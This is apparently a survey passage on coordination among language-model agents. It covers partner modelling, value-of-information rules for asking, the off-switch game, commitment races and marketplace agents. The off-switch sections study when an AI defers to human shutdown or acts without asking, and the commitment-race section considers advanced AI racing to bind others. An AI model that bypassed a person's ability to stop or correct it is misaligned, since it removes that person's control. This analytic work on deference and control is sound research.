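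In two grid tasks, each agent had to reach its own target without entering the other's square or swapping places with it. The second grid was narrower, so one agent had to step away from its target to let the other through. The last task came from Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen. The agents had to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps and deliver the soup. The researchers made the kitchen symmetrical, which removed any cue about who should do what.

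The table shows average results. Lower is better in the last three columns, where a failed run counts as the maximum number of steps, which is 30 in the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

| Orders of the two agents | Matrix game, last choice visible (points) | Matrix game, counts visible (points) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
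| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |

Pairs whose agents were one order of reasoning apart did well everywhere, and all other pairs did badly. Two order-1 agents scored nothing in the matrix game because each expected the other to switch letters after a failure and so kept its own letter every round. Two agents choosing by coin toss would have averaged 37.5 points. In this game, adding a layer of reasoning to one member of an order-0 pair raised the score by the full 75 points, but adding it to both did not raise it.

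Such large differences are more likely in these tasks because the tasks are symmetrical and usually have one right reply to each move, and because the researchers kept the models' randomness low. When they added a third letter to the matrix game and raised the randomness, two order-1 agents averaged 54 points in the version showing only the last choice, while an order-1 and an order-2 agent, supposedly well matched, averaged 46.5. Choosing at random would average 50 there, since two of the three letters suit any choice the partner makes. The researchers changed the number of letters and the randomness together, so the test can't show which mattered more.

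### Learning the partner's order

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's order as they interact. It treats each possible order as an expert that forecasts the partner's next move, and trusts the experts according to their records. In each round the agent

1. asks what an order-0, an order-1 and an order-2 partner would each do now;
2. adopts one of these forecasts;
3. picks the action that fits it best;
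4. watches what the partner does and marks down every expert that was wrong.

The researchers tried two ways of adopting a forecast. Follow-the-Leader always trusts the expert with the fewest mistakes. Hedge gives each expert a weight $w_k$, starting at 1, and draws an expert at random with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round it updates

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}$$

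where $\ell_k$ is 1 if expert $k$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. The learning rate $\eta$ was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose A meets B repeatedly at the ends of the one-lane corridor. The order-0 and order-2 experts predict that B will enter, and the order-1 expert predicts that B will wait. Each starts with a weight of 1, or a 33% share of the total. B waits, so the order-1 expert keeps its weight of 1 and the other two weights drop to $e^{-1}=0.37$. The order-1 expert's share rises to $1/(1+2\times0.37)$, or 58%. At the next meeting B waits again. The other two weights drop to $e^{-2}=0.135$, and the order-1 expert's share rises to $1/(1+2\times0.135)$, about 79%.

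A will now predict that B waits, and so enter itself, 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, A draws a wrong expert and waits too. If B had entered both times, the order-0 and order-2 experts would have tied at 47% each. The tie would not matter in the corridor, because both experts predict the same move and A would respond the same way to either.

With partners of a fixed order, both methods came close to a perfect match. Follow-the-Leader scored 70 or 75 points in the matrix game, and Hedge scored between 70 and 73. But when the adaptive agent met a copy of itself, two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0, while two Hedge agents scored about 68 when only the last choice was visible and 64 when the counts were visible. In the first grid, two Follow-the-Leader agents took 20.9 steps and two Hedge agents took 7.6. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to Hedge's greater exploration.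 Its random draws also break the symmetry between two identical agents, which otherwise revise their estimates in the same way and keep making the same choice.

Hedge has a proven limit on regret, the number of extra mistakes an agent makes compared with always trusting the expert that turns out best. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ experts, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\log N}$, so the extra mistakes per round shrink toward zero. This limit applies to forecasts of the moves the partner actually made. It doesn't guarantee good coordination with a partner whose moves depend on A's, and it is of little use if all three experts are poor.

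An agent can learn its partner's reasoning order only from situations where partners of different orders would act differently. In one Overcooked run, the agent's weights on the possible orders stayed level for four steps because the two agents' paths didn't conflict. At step 5, both wanted the same spot by the pot. An order-0 partner would push ahead and an order-1 partner would hold back, so the weights shifted immediately.

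The adaptive agent also worked with partners that don't use language models. It mostly classified two such partners, a simple planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, as order 0. Across a range of partners in Overcooked, it averaged 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 for the best fixed-order agent. The reinforcement-learning agent did equally well, at 49 steps.

### Writing and testing hypotheses in words

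The order of a partner's reasoning is a narrow description of it. A partner may always do the same thing, copy A's last move, or be incompetent, and none of these strategies appears on a list of three orders. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, describe an agent that has a language model write its own guesses. The agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, works as follows:

1. It stores what it has seen of the partner's actions and the rewards that followed.
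2. The language model reads this record and writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy, such as "this player always chooses rock".
3. For the new hypothesis and up to five of the best earlier ones, the model predicts what the partner will do next.
4. After the partner acts, the agent raises the value of each hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
5. The model sees the highest-valued hypotheses when it writes the next one, so it can refine a good guess instead of starting again.
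6. Once a hypothesis passes a set value, the agent plans around it and stops writing new ones until it starts to fail. Before then, the agent plans around its latest guess.

The rule for updating the value $V$ comes from psychological models of learning:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

with $r=1$ for a correct prediction and $r=-1$ for a wrong one. The threshold is 0.7. If a hypothesis starts at zero, correct predictions take it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it needs four in a row. One miss then drops it to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with a perfect long record falls to 0.4 after a single miss, which makes the agent quick to notice a change of strategy but also quick to abandon a good description of an erratic partner.

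Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds, running on GPT-4, in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of games for studying social behaviour in artificial agents. One game is a spatial version of rock, paper, scissors, in which players gather resources before each duel. In this game, Hypothetical Minds scored higher than every comparison agent against all nine types of opponent. Against an opponent that always played paper, it averaged 59.6 points, while the next best, Reflexion, a language-model agent that critiques its own past behaviour, averaged 13.2. Against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous choice, it scored 23.2, only slightly ahead of a simpler planning agent at 21.1.

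In a cooking game, its lead was larger when the partner was skilled, and so worth modelling. It earned 628 points to the runner-up's 403 with a skilled partner, and 427 to 398 with an unhelpful one.

Hypothetical Minds often lost in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains in a single round by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. With a partner that always cooperated, it scored 78.7, while the reinforcement-learning method OPRE scored 102.5. The researchers report that their agent often found a correct hypothesis but wasted time walking long distances for resources, and they suggest that this caused its losses. It outscored OPRE, 52.5 to 37.4, with a partner that copied its last move, where working out the partner's strategy matters more than walking efficiently.

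The researchers removed some steps in the rock, paper, scissors game to find out which ones mattered. GPT-4 could name the right strategy by reasoning alone, but not consistently. Scoring the hypotheses raised average rewards, and refining them helped most against the opponent that countered the previous choice. Keeping more than three old hypotheses added little.

With the standard setting, the method calls the language model eight times per round of hypothesis testing, and twice after a hypothesis has passed the threshold. It also keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each partner, so larger groups require more computation.

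### Letting a contradiction interrupt the plan

An agent can predict its partner's move correctly and still carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Suppose A is cooking rice because B was chopping meat. B then switches to cooking rice too. A notices but finishes its rice anyway, because the language model that chooses its tasks won't run again until the current task is done.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesBeliefAgent, an agent designed to close this gap. It models its partner by calculation, without a language model, and uses the result to decide when to interrupt itself.

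1. The agent starts with a list of six roles the partner might be filling in the kitchen, such as preparing rice or serving. It gives each a probability based on how often the partner has filled it so far, after adding one to every count. With no history, each role has a probability of 1/6. After the partner has prepared rice twice and done nothing else, that role has 3/8.
2. For each move it sees, the agent asks how likely it would be to make that move itself if it were in each role. This stands in for the partner's real habits, which it doesn't know.
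3. Before updating the probabilities, it checks how well the role it currently believes in explains the partner's latest moves, going back ten at most. If their combined probability is below 0.04, the agent registers a contradiction.
4. It interrupts its task only if it had also held that belief for three updates with at least 65% confidence, and hasn't replanned in the past six steps.
5. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If it has interrupted itself, the language model then picks a new task in light of the new estimate.

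The agent has to check for a contradiction before it updates its belief, because once it has revised the belief to fit the new moves, those moves no longer look surprising. The threshold also needs to suit the number of moves. Three moves with a probability of 0.3 each have a combined probability of 0.027, which falls below the threshold and correctly triggers a contradiction. Ten ordinary moves with a probability of 0.7 each have a combined probability of 0.028, so they wrongly trigger one too.

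Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent in a burrito-making version of Overcooked with twelve partners, each trained to prefer certain jobs. They compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that predicts the partner's intentions but doesn't interrupt a task when the partner changes course. In the most open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's role correctly almost equally often, 79% and 78% of the time. But even when they had identified the role correctly, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable task in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the figures were 38% and 28%.

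Rewards were less consistent. In the open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,533 points and ProAgent 732. With partners that preferred chopping and cooking, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 337 and ProAgent 388, when both used GPT-4o. In a third kitchen that forced the two players to depend on each other throughout, every language-model agent scored close to zero. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did better in most settings, which the researchers attribute to the language model's poor choice of tasks.

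The researchers also tested the separate effects of telling the language model the partner's role and letting the agent interrupt itself. In the open kitchen with the plating partners, the full agent, which had both features, earned 1,533 points. A version that could interrupt itself but wasn't told the partner's role earned 1,405. One that was told the role but never interrupted itself earned 1,190, and one with neither feature earned 1,080. Compared with the version that never interrupted itself, the full agent had a statistically clear reduction in unsuitable tasks in five of seven settings, but a statistically clear gain in reward in only two.

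In the same setting, agents that replanned often scored about as well as BayesBeliefAgent but interrupted themselves far more than its two times per game. An agent that replanned every ten steps earned 1,490 points with 43 interruptions per game, and one that used a second language model to decide when to replan earned 1,480 with 119.

Goel and colleagues also adapted Hypothetical Minds to their kitchens, where it did about as well as ProAgent and worse than BayesBeliefAgent in most settings. Writing out hypotheses had helped in one collection of games, but the advantage didn't carry over to this new game, at least in a rival team's adaptation.

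### Why prediction helps in some studies and hurts in others

Requiring a prediction lowered success in the household tasks of Szlatincsán and colleagues, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, found that asking agents to reason about the others cut one model's deadlock rate from 90% to 5%. In an earlier study, *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) had language models play a Chinese card game in teams of two, scored from −4 to +4. Instructions to reason about the other players raised GPT-4's average score from 1.26 to 1.39 with order-1 instructions and 2.17 with order-2 instructions. The same instructions lowered the score of Baichuan2-13B, a smaller model, from 1.12 to 0.85 with order-1 and 0.94 with order-2.

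Poor predictions are the most obvious explanation. The accuracy an agent needs depends on how much it loses when a prediction is wrong. Suppose a household robot saves five steps by leaving a plate for its partner, but loses twenty if the partner doesn't take it and the robot has to come back. Leaving the plate saves steps on average only if the prediction is right more than 80% of the time. The best planner in the household study correctly predicted its partner's next type of action 35% of the time.

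The evidence for this explanation is partly experimental. Cross and colleagues changed only how their agent checked its predictions, and its rewards changed. The household study shows only a correlation, which varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 lost less from predicting when its predictions were better, but the pattern was weaker for Gemini and absent for the two Llama models. Accuracy also can't be the only factor, because BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent were equally accurate and acted very differently.

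The studies also differ in whether the partner adapts. Mu and colleagues tested this directly by changing only the two agents' orders. Most of the opponents in the Melting Pot games followed fixed scripts or finished training before the test, and the partners in the burrito kitchens had fixed policies. Such partners may react to the agent's actions, but they don't revise their model of it. In the household study, both agents began predicting at the same time, so each may have left jobs to the other, much as two order-1 robots both give way. Nobody has tested this explanation there, though switching on prediction for only one agent would test it.

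Prediction may also distract an agent from what it can see. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that their planners committed too early, acting on the partner's expected move instead of the observed situation. They didn't test this explanation separately. The instruction to predict also lengthened the prompt and added a list of the partner's possible actions, and either change could have contributed to the worse performance.

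They tested whether predicting lowered success only because the planners couldn't see enough. They gave the two Llama planners a complete map of the house, with and without a constant view of the partner's activity. Predicting still lowered success in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points for the larger model and 2.3 to 6.2 for the smaller one. Missing information therefore explains at most part of the harm.

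The burrito experiments give some reason to doubt that thinking about a partner is distracting in itself. Adding the partner's estimated role to the language model's prompt raised average reward in most settings, though results varied widely between games. But in those experiments a separate program had inferred the role and assigned it a probability, whereas the household planners had to make a single guess themselves and then choose an action in the same reply.

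Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that a robot treat its prediction as a hypothesis and confirm it by observation before acting. In the two-lane corridor, A could expect B to move over but wait to choose its own lane until B starts to turn. This delays A by a second or two, and B may be waiting for the same reason.

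## Deciding whether to pause, ask or let the other agent decide

In the two-lane corridor, waiting for B to start turning costs A a second or two and may prevent a head-on meeting. The rule for deciding whether to wait also covers asking a question and handing over the choice. An agent should pause when the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the cost of the delay. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language-model agents in roughly the following form:

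$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid b_y)\;-\;\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a\mid b)\;>\;c$$

$\mathrm{EU}(a\mid b)$ is the expected value of action $a$ given the agent's belief $b$. During the pause, the agent might learn $y$, which would change its belief to $b_y$. The loss from the delay is $c$, which includes any trouble to the partner. Decision theorists call the left side the value of information, which is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. In the earlier calculation for the three-second check, the left side was the chance of a meeting times forty seconds, and $c$ was three seconds.

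### The off-switch game

A small game shows why the rule can favour deference. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The researchers wanted to know whether a machine has any reason to leave its off switch working, but their reasoning applies whenever one agent can let another decide.

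Let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, with doing nothing worth 0. Suppose the person knows $U$, approves every good action and stops every bad one. Compared with the robot's next best option, waiting for the person's decision then gains

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would miss by doing nothing, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so in this game deferring is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

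Suppose a household robot could clear a pile of papers off a desk and shred them. With probability 0.6 the papers are rubbish, and shredding them is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 they matter, and shredding them is worth −20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Shred at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask, and shred only if the owner agrees | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, minus the cost of delay |

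The robot should ask unless the delay and the interruption together would reduce the payoff by more than 6. Asking helps because the owner's answer depends on $U$. If the owner answered by flipping a coin, the robot would be equally likely to shred or do nothing, and asking would be worth −1 on average.

This result assumes that the robot's probabilities are about right, that the owner knows what the action is worth and answers accordingly, and that the robot and the owner have the same goal.

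### Partners who err and agents that are too sure

Suppose the owner answers wrongly with probability $e$, whether the papers are rubbish or not. The robot then loses some of the benefit of clearing rubbish and sometimes shreds papers that matter:

$$0.6\times10\,(1-e)\;-\;0.4\times20\,e \;=\; 6-14e$$

This reaches zero when $e$ is about 0.43. Above that, the robot should leave the papers alone even if asking causes no delay. If the delay reduces the payoff by 2, the limit drops to about 0.29.

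The limit on the owner's error rate also depends on how well the robot could do alone. If the papers were rubbish with probability 0.9, shredding them at once would be worth 7 and asking would be worth $9-11e$, so asking would be better only if the owner erred less than 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

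People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a partner who approves an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\tau))$, where a larger $\tau$ means noisier judgment. With $\tau=10$, the owner correctly approves clearing rubbish 73% of the time and wrongly approves shredding important papers 12% of the time, which makes asking worth 3.4. If the same overall error rate, 21%, applied equally to both kinds of paper, asking would be worth 3.1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

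An overconfident robot can do badly even with a perfect partner. Suppose it thinks the chance that the papers are rubbish is 0.99, when the true chance is 0.6. Ignoring the delay from asking, it expects a payoff of 9.7 from shredding them immediately and 9.9 from asking first, so it won't ask if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.2. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, the robot shreds the papers without asking and gets −2 on average, when asking would have averaged 5.

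Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received noisy evidence about their customers' preferences. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Adding more uncertainty made them more likely to wait but less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the partner knows everything the agent knows. In its main example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code it has works on 1.0 or on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

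| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (the deletion fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code, without saying whether the code is legacy or modern. The person does best to approve on version 2.0, where running the code is worth +2 on average, and refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1. Averaged over the four combinations of code and version, this policy is worth 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. That policy is worth an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, because running legacy code on the wrong version does little harm and the person can infer from the question that the code is modern.

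So even when its partner is perfectly rational and asking has no downside, an agent that aims only for the best result will sometimes act without asking. Here, if the assistant said which code it has, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by letting the other side decide alone.

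Partial fixes are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or adding a limited message channel makes the assistant defer less often in optimal play. A designer who wants the person to keep control may therefore need to make the agent ask even when asking lowers the average result, as it does here from 1.75 to 1.

### Getting language models to apply the rule

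A working agent rarely knows how likely each reading of a request is, or what each action would be worth to the user. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities, and set the value of success and the cost of a question themselves. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a small set of questions with a fixed range of answers, such as yes or no.
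3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on animal guessing, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test with Gemini that combined guessing and diagnosis, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65 when the penalty for each question was 0.05. When the penalty was 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The model probably overestimated the value of its questions, because with correct estimates the rule would on average do at least as well as never asking.

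The user may also be able to correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the robot puts the papers in a box instead of shredding them, so that the loss from a mistake is only 3. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, and asking is better only if the loss from asking is less than 1.2. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called REVOIR, which counts what a correction would teach the agent as part of the value of acting. In a question-answering test on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more.

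REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Reasoning for longer did not have the same effect. As an ordinary reasoning agent, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, without considering whether to ask.

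### Asking the wrong questions

An agent also has to pause for the right information. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, the best plan changed because vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline had no effect on it.

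The researchers used a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem, to identify which facts mattered. For each fact, the solver calculated how much even the safest plan could lose if the planner didn't know whether the fact was true. If the same plan was best either way, the loss was zero and asking about that fact wouldn't improve the plan.

The researchers told the models in advance that only their first plan would count toward the score. If the operator rejected it, the models could revise it up to twice.

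| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matched facts that didn't matter. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but uncovered only 37% of the relevant facts because it chose its questions poorly.

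The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" got no useful reply. A real dispatcher might well have answered it, so the test is harsher than some workplaces. But people were less helpful in correcting plans than simulations often assume. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that acts first and relies on corrections may therefore learn only that it was wrong.

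### Learning when to hand over

Robots can use records of earlier missions to learn when to ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot by offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored data instead of new trial and error. The data recorded how much past interventions had helped and how much progress the robot had made alone. In live missions with human supervisors, the learned policy reduced unnecessary alerts and made exploration more efficient. It also gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

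Such records may not exist for a new robot or a new supervisor. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this harder case. The agent never meets an expert during training, but in a new environment it has to decide when to act alone and when to hand over control to a human or artificial expert.

*AgentAsk* (2025) applies the idea to questions between artificial agents. A controller first learns from examples when, whom and what to ask. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the controller to work within limits on delay and cost.

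An agent can sometimes find a missing fact itself instead of asking for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search records, ask a person or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the fact. Suppose the fact has a 50% chance of being in the records and, if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact was never recorded. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

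In this model, an agent that has other work to do may be better off asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent works. If the agent needs ten minutes for its other work and the person takes eight minutes to reply, asking at the start adds no waiting time. The agent can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it first. This spares the person some effort, which matters more when several agents have questions for the same person.

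### How a partner can exploit waiting

In the off-switch game, both sides want the same outcome. When interests conflict, a partner may exploit an agent that waits. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In this version, each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
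| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A crash is so costly that going straight is better for A than swerving only if B goes straight with a probability below 1/12.

Now suppose B knows that A will wait to see what B does and then make its best reply. B locks its steering wheel in full view of A. A can only crash or swerve, so it swerves, which gives B 4 and A 1. Once B had locked the wheel, looking helped A avoid a crash. But A ended up with the lower payoff because B could count on it to look and adapt. If B had believed that A would drive straight without looking, B would have swerved.

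In the off-switch game, getting more information before acting can't hurt the robot, because the value of the action doesn't depend on whether the robot waits. In the game of chicken, however, agent B's move depends on how agent A makes decisions. The downside of pausing therefore includes what other agents will do once they know that A pauses.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead to a race. He considers consequentialists, meaning agents that judge their options only by what will follow and ignore how those options came about. Such an agent gives way to a driver who has locked the steering wheel, even if that driver did so to exploit this tendency. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first, possibly before it understands the situation. If both lock their wheels, they crash. The pressure to commit first may even discourage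 an agent from thinking about its opponent, because if it concludes that the opponent has already committed, it will want to give in.

Kokotajlo was concerned about advanced AI systems that can modify themselves. In his post, he describes his claims as strong but vaguely stated and weakly held. A note added in September 2020 calls the problem one of the most important to think about.

One reply is that an agent doesn't have to reward a bully. Suppose B knows in advance that A will go straight with probability $r$ even after seeing B lock its wheel. B's expected payoff from locking the wheel is then $4(1-r)-10r = 4-14r$. If $r$ is above 1/14, or about 7%, this is less than the 3 that B gets when both swerve, so bullying is unprofitable. If B is deterred, A never has to risk a crash.

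But if B locked its wheel before learning of A's policy, A's average falls from 1 to 0.2 at $r=1/14$. The policy is a commitment, so it can be part of a race too. Two agents that disagree about what outcome is fair may also each see the other as the bully.

Another reply is to make commitments provisional. Each driver announces a commitment, but neither is bound until a fixed delay has passed. Each can then confirm or withdraw, depending on what the other announced, so two drivers who both announced "straight" could still avoid the crash. But both sides have to accept the protocol, and they may race to confirm first.

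A third reply is to decide on a commitment without first modelling the other side, so that the other side's commitments can't influence the choice. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally relied on this idea. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that the proposed solution can keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

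These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. A race is most plausible between agents whose interests conflict and who can make visible commitments that are hard to undo. Delivery robots in a corridor seldom fit this description, because they can usually back out and robots from the same fleet gain nothing by forcing each other to give way. If the robots belong to rival companies, a designer has more reason to worry that others will learn to push ahead of a robot that always gives way.

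### The advantage of answering first

Speed can also be an advantage when nobody makes a threat. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market where language-model agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for restaurants and contractors. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay for one.

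The researchers found that the customer's agent chose the first of three proposals it received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, compared with 33% for a random choice. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so the advantage came from responding early.

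Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, but the smallest advantage they found was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

A business that paused to improve its offer would probably have lost the sale in this market. The customers' agents seldom paused to compare offers. That does no harm when the offers are equally good, but other results suggest that customers do lose. When agents received more search results, customers generally ended up worse off, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect this was partly because agents accepted early, poor proposals, though they didn't test this separately.

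All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently. A market operator could remove the advantage by holding all proposals until a closing time and then showing them together.

### Limits and defaults

A designer should work out how hard it would be to undo a mistake before letting an agent act without asking. If undoing it would be easy, the agent can act and let its partner correct it. The agent can often do the reversible part of a task immediately and ask before doing the rest. For example, the household robot could box the papers now and ask before it shreds them.

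Expected values are a poor guide when a single mistake could be irreparable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand steps. The paper's agent acts alone when a situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. This rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of an action's value, which may be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

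An agent should also keep asking for longer when the stakes are higher. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, while the penalty for each question was the same. Their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. An agent that uses the same threshold for every task will tend to ask too many questions about trivial matters or too few about serious ones.

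Every question needs a time limit that ends before the agent has to commit. Suppose the robot's owner answers in time with probability $q$ and always answers correctly. If the robot leaves the papers alone when no answer comes, asking is worth $6q$ minus the loss from delay. If it treats silence as permission to shred them, asking is worth $6q-2(1-q)$ minus the same loss. Before subtracting that loss, the two values are 3 and 2 when $q=0.5$, and 1.2 and −0.4 when $q=0.2$. In the last case, treating silence as permission makes asking worse than doing nothing.

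When an agent gets no answer, its best default is usually whatever it would do if it couldn't ask. A more cautious default makes sense when errors may be irreparable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that have no mentor but can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works only if abstaining is safe. A robot that stops in a doorway blocks it, so its default should be to back out and wait where others can pass.

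When the agent asks a question, it should tell the partner the deadline for answering and what it will do if it gets no answer, for example, "I'll leave the papers here unless you tell me by noon to shred them." *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the models used for such decisions must account for people's availability and the agent's permissions, and that an agent should respect the limits its user has set even if it could gain more autonomy.

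A default that is safe for one agent can fail when both agents use it. If A and B both wait at the corridor entrance whenever they get no answer, neither will go in.

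## Reviewing the planned action and revising it

After an agent has paused and learned something about its partner, it needs a criterion for deciding whether its draft action is good enough. A rule such as "never two robots in the corridor" doesn't help with an action that is merely inconvenient for the partner. A more general criterion weighs the action's effect on the partner against what the agent would gain.

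Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which is worth 10 to the robot but costs its partner 8, or a detour, which is worth 7 and costs the partner nothing. If the robot counts the partner's loss at a weight $w$, the shortcut scores $10-8w$ and the detour scores 7. The robot should change its plan when

$$10-8w<7,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w>0.375$$

At $w=0.3$, the robot takes its partner's loss into account and still takes the shortcut, by 7.6 to 7.

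### Counting what the agent leaves behind

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, build a weight of this kind into reinforcement learning. Their agent acts first, and others use the same place after it has finished. Its reward for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

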